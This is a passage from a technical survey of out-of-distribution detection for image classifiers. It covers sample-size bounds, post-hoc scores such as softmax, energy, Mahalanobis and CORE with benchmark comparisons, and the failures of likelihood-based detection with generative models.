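To fix the sample size in advance, we also need a bound R on the familiar region's diameter. The proof divides a ball of radius R into cubes whose diagonal is τ. One sample in a cube is enough for the rule to accept the whole cube. In D dimensions, the number of cubes M is less than

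(2√D · R/τ)^D.

Cubes with a probability below ε/M contain at most ε in total, so the learner can afford to miss them. It hits all the others with probability 1 − δ if it draws

N = (M/ε) · log(M/δ)

samples. (Garov and Chaudhuri print ε instead of δ inside the logarithm, which matters little unless δ is tiny.) For R = 10τ and ε = δ = 0.05, the bound is 2,400 samples in one dimension, 155,000 in two, 11 million in three and about 10²¹ in ten.

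But the cubes only have to cover the familiar inputs. If these lie on a smooth d-dimensional surface, the number of cubes needed is proportional to 1/τ^d, so the sample size has d in the exponent instead of D. The learner doesn't have to be given d. A wider gap also reduces the sample size, since doubling τ divides the number of cubes by 2^d.

Without a bound on the region, no fixed sample size is enough. For example, the region could contain 3,000 places, all more than τ apart, with familiar inputs at 2,000 of them and unfamiliar inputs at the other 1,000. A sample of 1,000 familiar inputs covers at most 1,000 places and gives the learner no way to distinguish the remaining familiar places from the unfamiliar ones. Accepting all the unsampled places means accepting every unfamiliar input, for a loss of α. Flagging them all means flagging at least half of the familiar inputs, for a loss of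 at least (1 − α)/2. A larger sample fails in the same way if there are proportionally more places, and an unbounded region always has room for them.

A non-uniform learner avoids this problem by measuring the region first. With ε = δ = 0.05, about 150 samples are enough to find, with 97.5% confidence, a ball that holds at least 97.5% of the familiar probability. The learner then uses the ball's radius to calculate how many more samples it needs.

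#### Smooth densities

Often nobody knows a safe τ. An alternative is to assume that a density f can't change abruptly:

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C · |x − y|^γ,

which is called Hölder continuity. If the unfamiliar density satisfies this with known C and γ, it is zero on the familiar support and at most C·τ^γ within τ of it. The learner can divide the region into small cubes and accept every cube that contains a sample, because few unfamiliar inputs fall that close to familiar ones. If it is the familiar density that is smooth, then few familiar inputs lie near unfamiliar ones, and the learner accepts only cubes that contain enough samples.

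This requires much more data than a known gap does. For example, in a region of length 10 with C = γ = 1 and ε = δ = 0.05, the unfamiliar density within τ of the familiar support is at most τ, so the detector accepts an unfamiliar input with probability at most 10τ. Keeping this probability at or below 0.05 requires intervals of length 0.005 and about 424,000 samples, compared with 2,400 for a known gap of 0.5. In D dimensions, halving ε multiplies the number of cubes by 2^(D/γ), but doesn't change it when the gap is known.

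The assumption also fits poorly with the manifold hypothesis. Data that lies exactly on a surface of dimension d < D has no density in the full space. Noise can give the data a density, but that density may change very steeply across the surface, which makes C large.

Fang and colleagues get a faster rate by making stronger assumptions. They require the equal mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs to have a density between two positive bounds relative to a fixed reference measure, which prevents the unfamiliar inputs from all lying in one tiny gap. If the class of rules has finite VC dimension and always contains a perfect rule, the excess risk falls almost as fast as 1/√n, with no dimension in the exponent. Choosing the reference measure, as in other uses, amounts to making an assumption about where unfamiliar inputs lie.

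#### Convex supports

If the familiar support is convex, the cautious procedure accepts the convex hull of the samples. It never accepts an unfamiliar input but may flag nearly all the familiar ones. Suppose 99% of the familiar probability is spread evenly around a circle and 1% over the disc inside it. The support is the disc, which is convex. The hull of any finite sample touches the circle at only finitely many points, so it contains at most 1% of the familiar probability.

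Garov and Chaudhuri therefore also require the familiar distribution to have a density, which ensures that the boundary has zero probability. The hull then contains almost all familiar inputs once the sample is large enough, but no fixed sample size works for all such distributions. For example, replacing the circle with a thin ring gives the distribution a density, but if the ring's thickness is one millionth of its radius, most familiar inputs are still outside the hull of 1,000 samples.

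### Whether benchmarks meet the assumptions

Detectors do reasonably well on many benchmarks, even though detection is hopeless in the worst case. Garov and Chaudhuri think it plausible that benchmark data happens to have helpful properties, such as a gap, and that practical cases are average cases rather than worst cases. They concede that their theorems fall short of explaining this success across diverse applications.

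There is some evidence of gaps between classes. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any one pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. No CIFAR-10 test image was closer than 0.220 to a training image of another class, and for handwritten digits the minimum was 0.812. *OCCAM* (2024) reports that classes in the 200-class Tiny ImageNet dataset are also typically some distance apart in the feature spaces of several networks. These distances are between familiar classes, so they only suggest how far away an unfamiliar class might be.

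Adding examples to a sample can reduce the smallest distance between examples with different labels, but can't increase it. In the house-number dataset, one image appears twice with different labels, so this distance was zero until Yang and colleagues removed the image. They acknowledge that they measured distances in datasets, not supports.

Even if the gap is real, CIFAR-10 has too few training images for the union of balls to work. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2024) classified each test image by its nearest training image, using the same distance. If its figures are error rates, as its text treats them, the nearest training image had the wrong label for 82% of CIFAR-10 test images. Each of these test images is at least 0.220 from its nearest training image, so balls of radius 0.21 would flag at least 82% of genuine test images. The gap theorem therefore can't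 explain why detectors succeed on CIFAR-10 if we measure the gap with this distance in pixel space.

It might still explain their success in feature space, where a network can bring images of one class closer together, as long as the network doesn't also map unfamiliar images onto familiar ones.

In some benchmarks, the familiar and unfamiliar classes overlap. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) examines the collections that researchers use as unfamiliar inputs for ImageNet classifiers, and reports that in some of them more than half of the images contain an object from a familiar class. A perfect detector of unfamiliar objects would accept these images as familiar and score poorly. A detector that scores well on such a collection must rely on something other than the absence of familiar objects, perhaps a difference in style.

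Garov and Chaudhuri give ImageNet-O, a collection of images from outside the ImageNet classes, as an example of a dataset that is geometrically separated from ImageNet. But according to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), models consistently mistake its images for familiar ones with high confidence. Both could be true if the separation exists in pixel space and the classifier's features don't preserve it.

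A controlled experiment could test this explanation by varying the gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, in the space the detector uses, while keeping image style and sample size fixed. It would also record how many held-out familiar inputs are closer to a training sample than the width of the gap. The explanation would gain support if detection got worse as the gap closed or as that number fell. It would be wrong, or at least incomplete, if detectors kept working after the gap was gone. *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* (2025) points out that such experiments are rare.

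Existing comparisons only suggest that the number of samples needed grows with dimension. *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (2018) found that the detectors of the time quickly approached random guessing as the test moved to realistic high-dimensional images. The higher dimension could explain this result, but so could the many other differences between realistic and simple images.

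The other proposed explanation, that detectors face average cases in practice, is also plausible. In the impossibility proof, every unfamiliar input lies in a gap chosen to make the learner fail. If unfamiliar inputs were instead spread evenly over [0, 100], only 1% of them would fall between 0 and 1, so a detector that accepted that whole interval would miss few of them. But defining an average case requires an assumption about which unfamiliar inputs are likely. *Deep Active Learning for Anomaly Detection* (2018) similarly concludes that detecting the anomalies in an unlabelled dataset requires a prior, meaning an assumption about how they are distributed.

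Deployment data can supply some of the missing information. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest studying detectors that receive a batch of unlabelled inputs rather than one input at a time. Their worst case becomes easy in that setting because, with α = 0.1, about 100 of 1,000 deployment inputs would equal y, while the reference sample contains none that do.

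## Detectors built on a trained classifier

Pixel distances can't explain why detectors succeed on CIFAR-10, and most practical detectors don't use them. Most are post-hoc, meaning that they compute a score from the outputs or last hidden layer activations of a classifier already trained on the familiar classes. Post-hoc detectors leave the classifier's answers unchanged and usually add little computation, but they can use only what the classifier learned, which for a pet classifier is only what helps to tell cats from dogs.

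### Scores from the outputs

The final layer of a classifier produces one number for each class, the logit f_k. The softmax converts the logits into probabilities:

p_k = exp(f_k) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ).

The oldest score uses the highest of the classifier's softmax probabilities p_k. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed flagging inputs for which this probability is low. The score is S(x) = −max p_k, with the minus sign added so that stranger inputs score higher. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection".

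A classifier tends to be less confident on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, even if it is overconfident on both. A digit classifier's average confidence on random noise was 91%, but its confidence still separated the noise from real digits with an AUROC of 0.90. The AUROC was 0.95 for separating CIFAR-10 images from photographs of scenes.

ODIN, a method from 2017, adds two steps. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, first divide every logit by a temperature T, often 1,000:

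p_k(x; T) = exp(f_k / T) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ / T).

They then change each pixel by a tiny amount ε in the direction that raises the top probability,

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log max p_k(x; T)),

and use the top probability of the altered image x̃ as the score. The change tends to raise the probability more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones, which widens the gap between them.

The effect of the temperature follows from exp(t) ≈ 1 + t for small t. With K classes and a large T, the top probability is approximately

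(1/K) · (1 + (f_max − f_mean) / T),

so the score depends on how far the top logit is above the average logit. For example, the logits (8, 2, 2) and (8, 5, −1) give ordinary top probabilities of 0.995 and 0.952. In both cases the top logit is 4 above the average, so at a high temperature the two inputs look almost equally familiar. How the other classes share the remaining evidence no longer matters much.

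ODIN reduced FPR@95 from 34.7% to 4.3% for one CIFAR-10 network tested on crops from Tiny ImageNet, and from 82.2% to 44.3% for the same architecture trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on shrunken Tiny ImageNet images. But Liang and colleagues chose T and ε using 1,000 held-out images from the same unfamiliar collection they tested on. They report that the choice of tuning images seems unimportant. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) nevertheless replaced this search with one that uses only familiar data, because an engineer doesn't know in advance which unfamiliar images will arrive.

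The energy score uses all the logits without normalising them:

E(x) = −log Σ_k exp(f_k).

A high energy means that there is little evidence for any of the known classes. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) relates it to the softmax score through the identity

log max p_k = f_max + E(x).

Familiar inputs tend to have a higher f_max and a lower E than unfamiliar ones, so adding the two cancels part of the difference that a detector needs. In one of the paper's examples, a familiar image and an image of a house number had top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

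Energy scores are skewed when some classes receive larger logits than others across the familiar data. If dogs usually have a top logit of 8 and cats one of 6, an ordinary cat looks stranger than an ordinary dog. *TriScore* (2026) tries to correct this by subtracting each class's average logit before computing the energy.

None of these scores reliably gets better at detecting inputs as they move farther from the data. Hein and colleagues proved that scaling up an input to a ReLU network almost always drives the top probability towards one. If the top logit also grows, the energy falls, and both scores make the input look increasingly familiar.

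### Scores from the features

Let h(x) be the list of activations in the last hidden layer. The Mahalanobis score treats each class as a Gaussian cloud in this feature space:

S(x) = min over c of (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c).

Here μ_c is the average feature vector of class c, and Σ is a covariance matrix that all classes usually share. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ scales the distance by how much the features normally vary in each direction. The trusted region is a union of ellipsoids, one around each class average. It estimates the support poorly if the classes have different shapes or aren't close to Gaussian. For the 2,048 features of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, Σ has about 2.1 million distinct entries to estimate.

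The nearest-neighbour score is the distance from h(x) to the k-th nearest training example in feature space, and it makes no assumption about the shape of the classes. When k = 1, the trusted region is Devroye and Wise's union of balls, built from activations instead of raw inputs. A larger k reduces the influence of isolated examples.

ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, uses the directions in which familiar features hardly vary. It finds the flat subspace that contains most of the variation in the training features. If r(x) is the part of h(x) that lies outside this subspace, the score is equivalent to

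S(x) = α · ‖r(x)‖ + E(x),

where α puts the residual on the same scale as the logits. We can think of α‖r(x)‖ as the logit of an extra class, "none of the above", competing with the real ones. The residual term describes a flat surface with a tolerance around it, so an unfamiliar input that lies within the surface adds nothing to it.

### The scores on four photographs

Suppose the pet classifier has only three features, a, b and c, and its logits are 2a for "dog" and 2b for "cat". The final layer does not use c. The average features are (4, 1, 1) for dogs and (1, 4, 1) for cats. Within each class the features vary independently, with standard deviations of 1, 1 and 0.25.

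| Photograph | Features | Logits (dog, cat) | Top probability | Energy | Mahalanobis score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dog | (4, 1, 1.25) | 8, 2 | 0.998 | −8.00 | 1.0 |
| Dog and cat together | (3.5, 3.5, 1) | 7, 7 | 0.500 | −7.69 | 6.5 |
| First aeroplane | (3, 0, 1) | 6, 0 | 0.998 | −6.00 | 2.0 |
| Second aeroplane | (4, 1, 2.5) | 8, 2 | 0.998 | −8.00 | 36.0 |

The top probability is lowest for the photograph of the two pets, which is in-distribution, and it can't separate either aeroplane from the dog. Energy ranks the first aeroplane as the most unusual input because both of its logits are low. The second aeroplane has the same logits as the dog, so no score computed from the logits can distinguish them.

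The Mahalanobis score detects the second aeroplane because its value of 2.5 for c is six standard deviations above the average. If the classes are Gaussian, a threshold of about 7.8 accepts 95% of familiar photographs. This threshold also accepts the first aeroplane. Euclidean distance would do worse, because the second aeroplane is only 1.5 from the average dog, while the photograph of the two pets is 2.5 away.

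### Doubt about the label and distance from the data

The top probability and ODIN measure uncertainty about which known label is correct. Their trusted region excludes inputs where the classifier is uncertain, whether or not any training data lies there. The Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores use the reference sample to estimate a region in feature space. That region includes any image that the network maps close to the reference images, however different it looks. ViM adds a distance to an output score. Energy measures the total evidence for the known classes, rather than uncertainty between them or distance from the data.

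We can test this distinction by checking each score on familiar images that the classifier gets wrong. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) did this in *One Model, Many Behaviors* with 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but with different training methods. One score they tested, GRAM, compares activation statistics from many layers with those of the training data.

| Average AUROC | Top probability | Nearest neighbours | GRAM |
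|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar images against correctly classified familiar ones | 0.907 | 0.891 | 0.897 |
| Unfamiliar images against misclassified familiar ones | 0.677 | 0.840 | 0.897 |
| Misclassified familiar images against correctly classified ones | 0.848 | 0.632 | 0.500 |

The top probability often doesn't distinguish difficult familiar images from unfamiliar ones. GRAM does, but it is no better than guessing at finding the classifier's mistakes on familiar images. Guérin and colleagues recommend keeping wrong answers from reaching the user. An engineer with that goal may therefore prefer the top probability, even though it scores lower at detecting unfamiliar inputs, or run both.

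### Rankings on current benchmarks

The OpenOOD benchmark lets researchers compare detectors on equal terms. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes it as providing consistent data splits and trained networks. Researchers using it group the out-of-distribution datasets into near ones, which resemble the training classes, and far ones, which resemble them less.

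*CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) compares 17 scores, including its own, on five networks and follows OpenOOD's grouping. The ResNets are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. ViT and Swin are transformers, which divide the image into patches and pass information between them. The table gives the average AUROC over eight unfamiliar collections for nine of the scores.

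| Score | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ViT-B, ImageNet | Swin-B, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.782 | 0.788 | 0.799 | 0.850 |
| Energy | 0.803 | 0.820 | 0.793 | 0.840 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.663 | 0.636 | 0.772 | 0.879 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.811 | 0.825 | 0.841 | 0.893 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.815 | 0.730 | 0.448 | 0.836 |
| ViM | 0.803 | 0.824 | 0.774 | 0.896 |
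| ReAct | 0.804 | 0.862 | 0.818 | 0.867 |
| ASH | 0.808 | 0.837 | 0.368 | 0.534 |
| CORE | 0.821 | 0.867 | 0.843 | 0.907 |

Mahalanobis++ scales every feature vector to the same length before computing the Mahalanobis score. ReAct caps unusually large activations, and ASH sets smaller activations to zero. Both then compute the energy score from the modified features.

ASH falls from third of these nine scores on ResNet-50 to last on Swin, while the Mahalanobis score rises from last to fourth. On ViT, ASH has an AUROC of 0.368, so it usually ranks out-of-distribution images as more familiar than in-distribution ones. Yang and colleagues explain that ASH relies on most activations being close to zero, as in a ReLU network, whereas a transformer's activations are spread more evenly.

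The nearest-neighbour score collapses on ViT at least partly for a different reason. For ImageNet, the comparison gave each method only about 1% of the training images, or 13 per class. With all of the images, the score's AUROC on ViT rises from 0.448 to 0.778, close to the 0.795 it reaches on ResNet-50. With 10% of them, it is 0.370, lower than with 1%. The ranking of this score therefore depends heavily on the size of the reference sample. Yang and colleagues attribute the poor results to hubness, in which a few training examples become the nearest neighbours of disproportionately many inputs.

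CORE splits the feature vector into the part that points along the predicted class's weights and the remainder, most of which the classifier ignores:

1. Compute the average remainder for each class from the training images.
2. For a new input, measure the cosine of the angle between its remainder and the average remainder of the predicted class.
3. Rescale this cosine and the negative energy so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on familiar data.
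4. Add them, and flag the input if the sum is low.

In the pet example, the cosine is 0.99 for the ordinary dog and 0.92 for the second aeroplane, although their logits are identical.

CORE had the highest average AUROC in the comparison, 0.849, and did not collapse on any of the five networks. Yang and colleagues argue that its two parts fail at different times because they come from perpendicular components of the features. But perpendicular components can still be statistically related, and energy also depends on the weights of the other classes, which can overlap with the remainder. On familiar data, the correlation between the two parts ranged from 0.06 to 0.49, and it was highest on one of the two networks where CORE didn't come first. Even CORE accepted an average of 59.2% of the unfamiliar images, as measured by FPR@95.

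The training method matters as well as the architecture. Krumpl and colleagues ran 21 detectors from OpenOOD on their 56 ResNet-50s. The interaction between detector and training method accounted for 21% of the variance in AUROC, more than either did alone. Detection improved with classification accuracy up to the level of the standard ResNet-50, about 76%, and then declined slightly. Krumpl and colleagues suggest that some training techniques that raise accuracy also compress the features, which increases the overlap between familiar and unfamiliar images. ReAct and ASH did best, or nearly best, on the standard network. Researchers usually develop detectors on that network, so published rankings may not carry over to networks trained differently.

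*ICONIC-444* (2026), which introduces a dataset of 3.1 million images, found that transformers and modern convolutional networks did not consistently beat older ResNets at out-of-distribution detection.

### Errors that remain in the features

Li and colleagues argue that a better scoring formula can't solve the problem. Feature scores measure whether an input produces unusual features, and output scores measure whether the classifier is unsure of the label. Neither measures whether the input came from a different distribution. Their experiments separate the ways this mismatch causes errors.

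The most basic failure occurs when the classifier maps unfamiliar inputs to the same features as familiar ones. In one experiment, a ResNet-18 trained on the aeroplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10 classified them with 95% accuracy, but the Mahalanobis score detected dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Training did not require the network to distinguish dogs from cats, and their features overlapped almost entirely.

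To measure how common this is, they trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, to separate familiar from unfamiliar images using the network's features. The oracle learns from labelled examples of both, which a real detector never has. On ImageNet-OOD, a collection of images from classes outside the standard 1,000, the oracle still made errors on held-out images. Even with features from the largest network they tested, a transformer called DINOv2 ViT-G/14 trained on internet-scale data, the oracle's AUROC was below 0.95.

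Li and colleagues call this error irreducible, which is slightly too strong because their oracle is limited to a flat boundary, and a curved one might separate some of the remaining images. But the best of the six practical scores they tried was consistently worse than the oracle, so the oracle's error understates the error of existing methods.

A second source of error is that most feature directions are irrelevant to any particular kind of unfamiliar input. In the pet example, the second aeroplane differs from dogs only in c. Including a and b in the score adds normal variation that can hide this difference. In a real network, hundreds of irrelevant directions can add such variation.

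To measure the effect, Li and colleagues found the main directions of variation in familiar and unfamiliar features combined. They kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever number gave the Mahalanobis score its highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by over 10 percentage points on average across four ImageNet networks. For the two transformers among them, it closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle.

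However, finding these directions requires examples of the unfamiliar inputs, and the right directions differ between collections. For one transformer, the 32 directions that helped detect ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on plants and animals from iNaturalist and on photographs of textures. ViM chooses its directions from familiar data alone, but on the transformers it was little better than the plain Mahalanobis score, and sometimes worse.

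Output scores have these problems too, because the logits are computed from the same features. They also don't distinguish uncertainty about the label from uncertainty about whether the input is familiar. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so a good classifier should be unsure which label to give. When Li and colleagues compared only these familiar images with ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC of output scores fell to about 0.6. Conversely, a ResNet-50 was as confident about many striped textures as about familiar images, and all the output scores detected the textures about as well as guessing would.

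Li and colleagues then tested four output scores on 14 ImageNet networks and three out-of-distribution datasets. The average FPR@95 was 66.5% for the top probability and more than 60% each for the largest logit, the entropy of the probabilities and the energy.

### Proposed repairs

Combining feature and output scores helps only if they fail on different inputs. Li and colleagues added the normalised Mahalanobis score to the top probability, which improved detection of textures for some networks but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. The CORE results are more favourable to combinations, though they come from other networks and datasets. A combination can't detect an unfamiliar image whose features match those of a familiar one.

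#### Training on sample outliers

Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2018, adds unfamiliar examples to the training data. The network learns to classify familiar images as usual and to give equal probability to every class on the outliers. It minimises

(average loss on familiar images) + α · (average loss on outliers, with all K classes equally likely as the target).

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 in this way on CIFAR-10, with a separate collection of natural images as outliers. Detection improved on most of the collections with new classes, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers. Classification accuracy fell by more than 10% on familiar objects in changed conditions, such as blurred or noisy photographs. Training had made the network's predictions less confident on a wide range of images, including some that it could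 otherwise have classified correctly. This shrinks the competence region, which is a serious drawback where conditions change more often than new kinds of object appear.

*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that a network trained to give low energy to familiar inputs and high energy to outliers ranks inputs, in the ideal case, the same way as an ordinary classifier that separates the two training sets. The choice of outliers therefore defines what counts as an anomaly, as with Steinwart's artificial samples. Training does not determine the scores of inputs unlike either set.

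#### Ensembles

Another approach is to train several networks and flag the inputs on which they disagree. For a group of networks,

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + disagreement.

If two networks both give a photograph a 50% probability of "dog", the entropy of their averaged prediction is 0.69 and the disagreement is zero, as it should be for a photograph of a dog and a cat together. If one gives "dog" a 99% probability and the other gives "cat" 99%, the entropy is again 0.69, but 0.64 of it is disagreement. In principle, disagreement can separate an ambiguous but familiar input from one that the training data provides little information about.

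Li and colleagues object that disagreement shrinks as familiar data accumulates, while unfamiliar inputs remain just as common. They took features from a fixed ResNet-18 and estimated the uncertainty in a final layer that classified aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, this uncertainty shrank and detection worsened to about the level of a single network.

That experiment varied only the final layer, whose weights a large enough sample can determine almost completely. In a whole network, many settings of the weights can agree on every familiar input and still give different answers on other inputs, so an ensemble could keep disagreeing there even with unlimited familiar data. This disagreement is not guaranteed, because if all the networks use the same feature to recognise dogs, they can all confidently label the same aeroplane a dog.

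#### An extra class

Perhaps the most direct fix is to add a class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class, and tested it on the other classes of CIFAR-100. It assigned bottles and cans to the extra class, since they resemble cups, but failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups or skyscrapers. The extra class can work well when engineers know roughly what the unfamiliar inputs will look like. Collecting representative examples is much harder for a self-driving car, because each unfamiliar input may be different.

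### Larger pretraining, and near and far inputs

Pretraining a network on a broad collection before adapting it to the task can supply features that the task itself doesn't require, such as those that separate dogs from cats in a network that only has to recognise cats and trucks. Li and colleagues agree that this generally improves detection. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the energy score accepted 78% of ImageNet-OOD with a ResNet-50 and 47% with DINOv2 ViT-G/14. They object that the improvement is slow and that the same two sources of error remain.

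The case for pretraining is stronger on easier collections. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) applied a Mahalanobis score without class labels to the features of DINOv3, a family of networks trained on unlabelled images. Over nine pairs of familiar and unfamiliar collections, the average AUROC was 0.984 with the small version, 0.990 with the base and 0.994 with the large. On the hardest pair, it rose from 0.864 to 0.970. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that features from DINOv2, DINOv3's predecessor, worked well for detecting scenes, textures and iNaturalist images without further training. The Mahalanobis score is simple and dates from 2018, so better features seem to account for much of this success.

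These results do not show how well such detectors handle unfamiliar inputs that closely resemble familiar ones. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) collected 655 such images from ImageNet's validation set, each mistakenly given one of the 1,000 ImageNet labels. One shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, labeled "electric ray". Annotators checked that each image contained no object from a familiar class and agreed on what it did show.

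They tested 21 detectors on each collection and reported the best result. For EVA02-L, the most accurate of their eight classifiers, the FPR@95 figures were:

| Unfamiliar collection | Unfamiliar images accepted |
|---|---|
| Plants from iNaturalist | 1.2% |
| OpenImage-O, a broad collection of photographs | 5.8% |
| NINCO, checked for familiar objects | 16.9% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 18.8% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% |

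Detectors built on the same classifier can therefore be excellent at detecting plants and poor at detecting near-misses. Even these figures are optimistic, because they come from the best of 21 detectors, and picking that detector requires knowing the results in advance.

The 18.8% for ImageNet-OOD also needs caution because EVA02-L was pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection that includes the classes ImageNet-OOD is drawn from. The network has therefore already learned about these classes, even though they are outside the classifier's 1,000 labels. Li and colleagues had noticed that networks with this kind of pretraining show a sudden jump in detection on ImageNet-OOD without becoming much more accurate.

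The new collection could be hard for two reasons. Its images come from the same source as the familiar ones, so a detector can't use differences in photographic style. People had also mislabelled these images, which selects for ones that closely resemble the class on their original label. Rozumnyi and colleagues report that over half show a near relative of that class, such as a different breed or a closely related species. Both explanations apply to the same images, so we can't tell from the comparison how much each contributes.

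Larger models helped only moderately here. The best detector accepted 80.2% of the images with ResNet-50 (26 million parameters) and 64.4% with DINOv3 (6.7 billion parameters).

Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested networks that compare images with text. Such a network can classify an image by finding the class name that matches it best. To detect unfamiliar images, they added names of things outside the 1,000 classes and computed

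(total similarity to familiar names) / (total similarity to familiar and added names).

A low value suggests that the image shows something unfamiliar. Without added names, the best detectors accepted an average of 77.8% of the unfamiliar images across eight networks. With about 19,600 added names, which a language model produced by listing close relatives of each familiar class, the average fell to 58.6%. With the true names of the 522 unfamiliar classes added instead, the average was 13.8%, and the figure for the best network was 6.0%.

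These networks' features therefore contained most of the information needed to recognise the unfamiliar images, but using it required knowing what to look for. Li and colleagues similarly found that choosing the right feature directions greatly improved detection, but the right choice depended on the unfamiliar collection. Nobody has the list of 522 names in deployment, but an engineer can still list likely confusions for each class. For the pet classifier, "fox" and "wolf" would be more useful additions than "aeroplane" if people are likely to photograph wild animals.

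## Detectors built on a model of the input density

A classifier's features leave out whatever its task did not require. A more direct approach is to fit a probability density p(x) to the familiar inputs themselves, without labels, and flag any new input whose density is low. The trusted region is then a level set of the fitted density. Christopher Bishop proposed this in 1994 as a check on neural networks.

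For images, the density usually comes from a deep generative model, a network that can also produce new images. One kind, the normalising flow, is an invertible function f that turns an image x with D pixel values into a list z of D numbers. Training adjusts f until these lists look like draws from a standard Gaussian distribution. The density of an image then follows from

log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|,

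where p_Z is the Gaussian density and the second term corrects for how much f stretches the space around x. Another kind, the autoregressive model, predicts each pixel from the pixels before it and multiplies the probabilities. Researchers call either result the likelihood of the image.

### Foreign images with higher likelihoods

The plan failed on ordinary images. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a normalising flow, on CIFAR-10 and computed likelihoods for photographs of house numbers. They report bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by D, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood. The CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.46 bits and the house numbers 2.39. Over 3,072 pixel values, that gap means the density is about 10^994 times as high for the house numbers. A Glow model trained on Fashion-MNIST,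 which contains small pictures of clothing, averaged 2.96 bits on its own test images and 1.83 on handwritten digits.

House numbers also received higher likelihoods than images like the training data when the model was trained on celebrity faces (CelebA) or ImageNet. PixelCNN, an autoregressive model, failed in the same way, as did a variational autoencoder, which estimates the density through a compressed code. The whole distribution of likelihoods was shifted, so a few outliers can't explain the result. Stopping training early would not have prevented it. In Glow, the second term of the formula accounted for the house numbers' higher likelihoods, but they still scored higher in a version where that term is the same for every image.

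The failure disappears when the training and test datasets are swapped. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) reports an AUROC of 0.063 for a flow trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers, and 0.987 for the reverse. Flagging high likelihoods instead of low ones would therefore fix the first case but make detection fail in the second.

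### High density with little probability

A region can have a high density and contain almost no probability if its volume is small enough. For a standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions, the density at the origin is e^500, or about 10^217, times the density at a distance of √1,000, or about 31.6. The volume of a thin shell of radius r is proportional to r^999, so the probability that a sample falls in the shell is proportional to r^999 · exp(−r²/2), which peaks at a radius of about 31.6. Nearly all samples lie between 29 and 34 from the origin, and the chance of drawing one close to the origin is negligible.

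Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggest that out-of-distribution images similarly lie in regions where an image model has high density but rarely generates samples. An entirely black image had the highest density of all the inputs tested on a Fashion-MNIST model, yet the model never generated one. A model trained on CIFAR-10 likewise does not generate house numbers. They therefore recommend testing whether an input belongs to the typical set, which contains the inputs whose −log p(x) is close to its average value, the entropy H. For the Gaussian, this set is the shell around radius 31.6.

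### Small errors in the fitted density

Later researchers applied this explanation to the true distribution of the data. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, reject this because it implies that the process behind CIFAR-10 could produce a house number, though very rarely. They think it more plausible that the supports of the two distributions don't overlap, although they concede that nobody can test this. If they are right, a perfect model would give house numbers a density of zero, and the high likelihoods are estimation errors.

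Such errors can be tiny. Suppose the familiar distribution is spread evenly over a million images, there are 100 foreign images, and a model moves 0.01% of the probability from the familiar images to the foreign ones, divided evenly. Each foreign image now has a probability of one in a million, slightly more than each familiar image. Neither inspecting generated images nor measuring the mean log-likelihood of familiar images would expose the problem, because a batch of 1,000 generated images would contain 0.1 foreign ones on average, and the mean log-likelihood would fall only from −13.8155 to −13.8156.

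Zhang and colleagues also consider the typical set an arbitrary choice. For a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, the typical set of 1,000-flip sequences contains those with about 750 heads. It excludes the sequence of 1,000 heads, although that sequence is 3^250, or about 10^119, times as probable as any particular sequence with 750. Replacing one of the typical sequences with the all-heads sequence gives a set of the same size with slightly more probability. The argument seems correct, yet anyone who saw 1,000 heads would suspect a different coin, because they have an alternative in mind that the density of the familiar data does not supply.

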